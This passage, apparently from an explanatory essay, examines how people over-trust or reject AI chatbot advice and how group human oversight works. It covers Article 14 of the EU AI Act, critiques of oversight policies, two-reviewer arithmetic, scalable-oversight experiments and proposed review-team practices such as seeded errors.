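All three measures improve accuracy when the chatbot is right half the time, as it was in the experiment. When it is right nine times in ten, highlighting and implied answers make people less accurate than plain advice does. Implied answers start to reduce accuracy once the chatbot is right in more than about 70% of disagreements. These figures are only illustrative, because the drops in how often people followed correct advice could be due to chance, and people would probably follow a more accurate chatbot more often.

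Lower accuracy can be worth accepting if wrong advice is especially harmful. In the example with 90 right answers, implying the answer stops people from adopting wrong advice 1.9 times but makes them reject right advice 7.2 times. This is worthwhile only if adopting wrong advice does, on average, nearly four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That may be true for drug doses, but it is unlikely for most everyday questions.

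The benefit also depends on how good people are at the task. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the user's. If the user is right 80% of the time, the chatbot will be right in only about two-thirds of their disagreements, and the implied answer would help about as much as it hurt. On the logic questions, where people were right 36% of the time at first, the chatbot would be right in roughly nine disagreements out of ten. Measures that make people reject more advice, both good and bad, therefore suit experts better than beginners.

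People reject a lot of good advice without being encouraged to. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. They chose correctly between following and overriding the advice about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed it.

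In the same experiment, one measure improved results without making people better at telling right advice from wrong. When the AI gave separate advice for each type of data it used and explained its reasoning, participants made the right choice in 66.9% of trials, up from 61.8%. They did better because they followed the AI more often, and it was usually right.

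## Human oversight carried out by groups

Warnings, source links and cognitive forcing are meant to change how one person treats an answer. Organisations that use AI for hiring, policing or medicine also rely on human oversight, in which people monitor a system and can correct, reject or stop its outputs. Several people often share this work. For example, a caseworker might review a recommendation, a manager approve it, and an auditor look at a sample of decisions months later. Few studies examine such groups, so most evidence about oversight comes from people who reviewed AI outputs while working alone.

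### What a reviewer has to do

To stop a bad output, a reviewer must notice the error, judge it serious enough to matter, have the authority to reject the output, and then reject it. In a group, different people may take these steps. For example, a junior analyst may notice that a chatbot's summary leaves out a contract clause, but if only a manager can send the summary back, oversight also depends on the analyst telling the manager.

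The rating-use gap undermines oversight when a reviewer notices an error, thinks it matters and could reject the output, but approves it anyway, perhaps because rejecting it would mean redoing the work. A reviewer's stated doubts are therefore poor evidence that oversight works. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of the outputs that contain serious errors but rejects only three-quarters of those. They stop 60% of the faulty outputs and let 40% through. An employer who asked the reviewer about the faulty outputs would hear sound criticism of 80% of them and might conclude that oversight was working. Training the reviewer to recognise every faulty output would raise the share they stop to 75%, while getting them to reject all the ones they already recognise would raise it to 80%.

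General scepticism is even less informative, because a reviewer who doubts every AI output equally has no basis for choosing which ones to reject.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of regulated products. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The rules could apply to a company that builds a language model into software for selecting job applicants, but not to a student who asks a chatbot for the speed of sound.

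The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the oversight requirement. The provider, usually the company that developed the AI system, must supply the system in a form that lets reviewers carry out tasks roughly matching the steps of oversight.

| Step | What Article 14 says reviewers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Notice the error | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and remain aware of automation bias |
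| Judge whether it matters | Interpret the output correctly |
| Have the authority to reject it | Decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, or stop it |
| Reject it | No separate requirement |

Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 gives reviewers the power to reject an output but doesn't oblige them to do so when they think it is wrong. Under these rules, a reviewer could be well trained and have full power to override the system, yet seldom do so.

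The clause on automation bias describes it as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Being aware of this tendency should help people who had never considered that they might trust a system too much. It helps people less if they already know they rely on AI too much, like one of the graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed.

Article 14 also contains a rule for groups, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

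The oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed sensitive uses, including biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
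| Systems that are regulated products or their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers may keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also relaxed a more general duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must only take measures to support that understanding.

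### Whether the law can produce effective oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that it makes the wrong party responsible, or at least leaves out another party that should share responsibility. Providers control the system's design and instructions, but the organisations that use it control workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in the duties of providers, though Laux and Ruschemeier think a matching duty for these organisations can plausibly be read into Article 26.

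They also worry that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to notify users and just add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. On their reading, providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. General warnings about AI errors have had weak and mixed results, which supports their concern.

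Proving a violation would be hard. A single approval of a wrong output rarely shows bias, because a careful reviewer can also make a mistake. An investigator would need a series of decisions, and might check time stamps to see whether a reviewer was approving outputs too quickly to have read them.

In some cases, people also disagree about which output is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider treats a selection as unfair if any group's success rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. A reviewer might still consider it fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such figures than on context. An investigator couldn't easily tell whether a reviewer who approved the selection was biased towards the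 system or simply disagreed with the provider's test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* raises the related problem that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight.

Green (2021) makes a more fundamental objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask of them. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States overrode their risk-assessment software, they often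 did so to detain defendants it had recommended releasing.

Green also cites a more encouraging study of a child-welfare system in Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Most of the research concerned systems that produce a score or a match, and a chatbot's written reasoning could make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive. But chatbots probably present the same basic difficulty, which is that organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

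Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only if people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it. Their reliance on oversight resembles a rating-use gap within an institution, whose leaders think a system is poor but use it because someone else will check the results. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and to win public approval before using them.

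### Oversight as accountability

Oversight may be worth having even if it catches few errors. A person who is denied a benefit can ask an official for reasons and challenge them, which is harder when software alone made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias could reflect lawmakers' choice to tolerate some human error so that people still make the decisions.

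Green replies that oversight often puts the blame on the wrong people. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, but also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A match that is right once in 25 times might be worth following up as a lead if checking it takes little work, but it doesn't justify an arrest. The officers should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen the system and were responsible for how officers used it.

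The accountability argument therefore supports oversight only if the reviewer has enough time and authority to reject outputs, and the people who chose the system remain answerable for that choice. Even then, accountability doesn't replace accuracy, because having someone to complain to helps a person who was wrongly arrested but doesn't undo the harm of the arrest.

### Two reviewers

The two-person rule for biometric identification may catch more errors, but how many more depends on how careful the two reviewers are and how often they make the same mistakes.

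Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of false matches, whether by overlooking them or by approving them despite doubts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given false match 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If they effectively share one judgement half the time, perhaps because the second reviewer defers to the first, they miss 40% in that half and 16% in the other, an average of 28%.

Each may also relax because the other is checking. If both then miss 60% of false matches, independently, together they miss 36%.

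| | Each reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 40% | – |
| Two careful reviewers, independent | 40% | 16% |
| Two careful reviewers, one shared judgement half the time | 40% | 28% |
| Two relaxed reviewers, independent | 60% | 36% |
| Two relaxed reviewers, one shared judgement half the time | 60% | 48% |

Two relaxed but independent reviewers are only slightly better than one careful reviewer, and they require twice the staff. If they also share a judgement more than about a sixth of the time, they are worse than the one careful reviewer. These comparisons use invented percentages, but Cymek and colleagues' control-room experiments suggest that people relax when they believe someone else is monitoring, and Skitka and colleagues found that two-person aircrews made as many automation errors as people working alone.

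The word "separately" in Article 14 should make the second reviewer less likely to defer to the first, at least if organisations take it to mean that the second doesn't see the first one's conclusion. The reviewers still can't be fully independent, because both are checking the same match from the same system. If London's police officers generally overestimated their system's accuracy, two of them would probably have made many of the same mistakes. The law also allows exceptions to the rule in some areas, including policing.

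A second reviewer also causes more correct matches to be rejected, because either reviewer can reject a match. If each independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair rejects 19%. The additional rejections are reasonable when a false match could lead to an arrest, but less so for routine decisions.

### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

Reviewers could compensate for these weaknesses by investigating each output more thoroughly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for people who know little about the subject. Their work is part of scalable oversight research, which looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Participants worked individually, so the results are only indirect evidence about groups.

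In the one of two studies that used more questions, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and adjusted their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

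After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and this was true even of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and participants who confirmed one of them may have become more confident in the conclusion.

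The research had some value, since participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But they ended up with 74% of answers correct, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions suggested by the model. They could have got 75% by accepting all the model's answers without doing any research.

It is harder to say how much of this was confirmation bias. The model may have been wrong on questions where the easiest web pages to find were also misleading, and an open-minded researcher might then have drawn the same conclusion. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing the model's answers got 73% right on average, but Recchia and colleagues did not randomly assign them to this group, and ten people are too few for a close comparison.

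Scores varied much more among the ten people who didn't see the model's answers. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for people who saw the answers. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants with AI, while two others scored 50% and 58%. We would expect this pattern if seeing the model's answers led people towards the same conclusions. If so, two reviewers who have both read a chatbot's answer are less independent than two who haven't, and the second adds less to the review.

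In the other study, 192 online participants each discussed four similar questions with an earlier OpenAI model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did not do significantly better than the rest overall, but in an exploratory analysis they did better when the model's own answer was wrong. Across both groups, participants got 71% right, again slightly below the model's 75%.

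Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, as people and a model together outperformed either alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that people had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That is a good strategy, but it works only while reviewers know things the model doesn't. Models have since improved a great deal, so reviewers now know fewer things that models don't, though they also have fewer errors to catch.

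These participants had good reason to trust the model, so their mistakes are closer to overtrust than to using answers they judged to be poor. A reviewer who distrusts a chatbot might instead look for evidence against its answers and become too confident in rejecting them. The experiments did not test this.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI to inform governments, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It concludes that people show automation bias in some contexts, and that evidence of this has accumulated for tasks done with generative AI. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

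The report highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, which fits the view that people accept poor answers for convenience. They were also less likely to correct one if they had a more favourable attitude to AI, as classic automation bias predicts. Making reviewers more sceptical would therefore address only the second cause.

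Bengio and colleagues point out that people may delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so measures that make them do the work themselves remove some of the benefit and go against their incentives. They also report that after using AI for several months, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Some researchers fear that a loss of skill could weaken oversight of AI in important sectors, but Bengio and colleagues call such wider effects highly speculative. Their discussion of automation bias concerns individual users, so it offers little guidance on whether adding reviewers helps.

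### Practices for review teams

Several practices could help groups that review AI outputs get their members to act on doubts and find out whether they do. Researchers have tested parts of these practices on individuals, but the practices' value for teams reviewing a chatbot's work is mostly inferred.

Each reviewer could record a judgement before seeing the AI's output or a colleague's opinion. Studies of individuals who answer before seeing AI advice have had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave a first estimate and still became more confident in wrong answers, probably because most were close to guessing at the start. The practice should work better for reviewers who know the subject. In a group, it should also keep the first or most senior speaker from setting everyone's opinion, but this is an inference from the arithmetic of shared judgements. Answering first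 takes most of the effort that using the AI would save, so a team might do it only for high-stakes outputs or a random sample. Hiding the AI's answer does little good if reviewers can guess it.

Naming one person to check the chatbot's figures stops each group member from hoping that someone else will do it. The closest evidence is that Cymek and colleagues' control-room participants checked more when they expected feedback on their own monitoring, but that task is quite different from judging a chatbot's answers. Green's criticism also applies, because a named checker who lacks the time or authority to reject an output only serves as someone to blame.

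Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it makes accepting a doubtful output easier than rejecting it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation is 70% likely to be wrong, and rejecting it requires a form that takes 15 minutes. If the reviewer would lose L minutes from a wrong decision, the expected loss is 0.7L minutes for accepting and 0.3L + 15 for rejecting. Rejecting saves the reviewer time only if L is above 37.5. If the reviewer bears only a fifth of the total loss from a wrong decision, that total must be above 187.5 minutes before rejecting saves the reviewer time.

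Asking for equally detailed reasons either way would remove this advantage. One sentence per decision might be enough, to limit the time reviewers spend writing. The records would also give investigators the series of decisions that Laux and Ruschemeier say investigators need. This remedy is inferred from the cost model, and it could easily fail if reviewers paste in the same sentence every time or ask a chatbot to write it.

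**Seeded errors.** An organisation can insert outputs it knows to be wrong, count how many its reviewers stop, and withdraw the rest before anyone acts on them. Knowing in advance which outputs are wrong avoids much of the difficulty of deciding this afterwards. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal for "reliance drills". Experimenters have long used planted errors to measure automation bias, but using them routinely at work is still a proposal.

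Small drills with planted errors give imprecise results. If a reviewer misses 8 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. With enough of them, an organisation could still test whether its second reviewer is worth having. If each reviewer misses 40% of the errors and both miss the same 28%, instead of the 16% expected from independent reviewers, they are missing many of the same errors.

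None of these practices directly measures how often reviewers use outputs they judge to be poor. An organisation could measure this by asking reviewers to rate each output before deciding what to do with it, then comparing the ratings with the decisions. The table shows invented figures for 200 outputs.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 147 | 3 |
| Rated poor | 35 | 15 |

The reviewers rejected 18 outputs, or 9%. This override rate alone is not enough to judge their oversight. It would be about right if 9% of the outputs were seriously wrong and the reviewers had found them all. But they also approved 35 of the 50 outputs they rated poor, a rating-use gap of 70%. Another team could have the same override rate and no gap if it rated 18 outputs poor and rejected exactly those.

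Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a person isn't really making the decision. But a target for overrides would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting good outputs. Asking why reviewers approved the 35 outputs would be more useful. Some may have had flaws too small to matter, and approving those would be sensible. Reviewers may have approved others because they were short of time or expected a colleague to catch the problem.

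In a group, members would need to rate each output privately before discussing it. The organisation could then distinguish members who objected and lost the argument from those who thought the output was poor but said nothing. Comparing ratings with approvals is a method adapted from the laboratory, and it is untested in the workplace. Reviewers who know about the comparison might also rate outputs more generously to match what they intend to approve, which would remove the gap from the records without improving their decisions.
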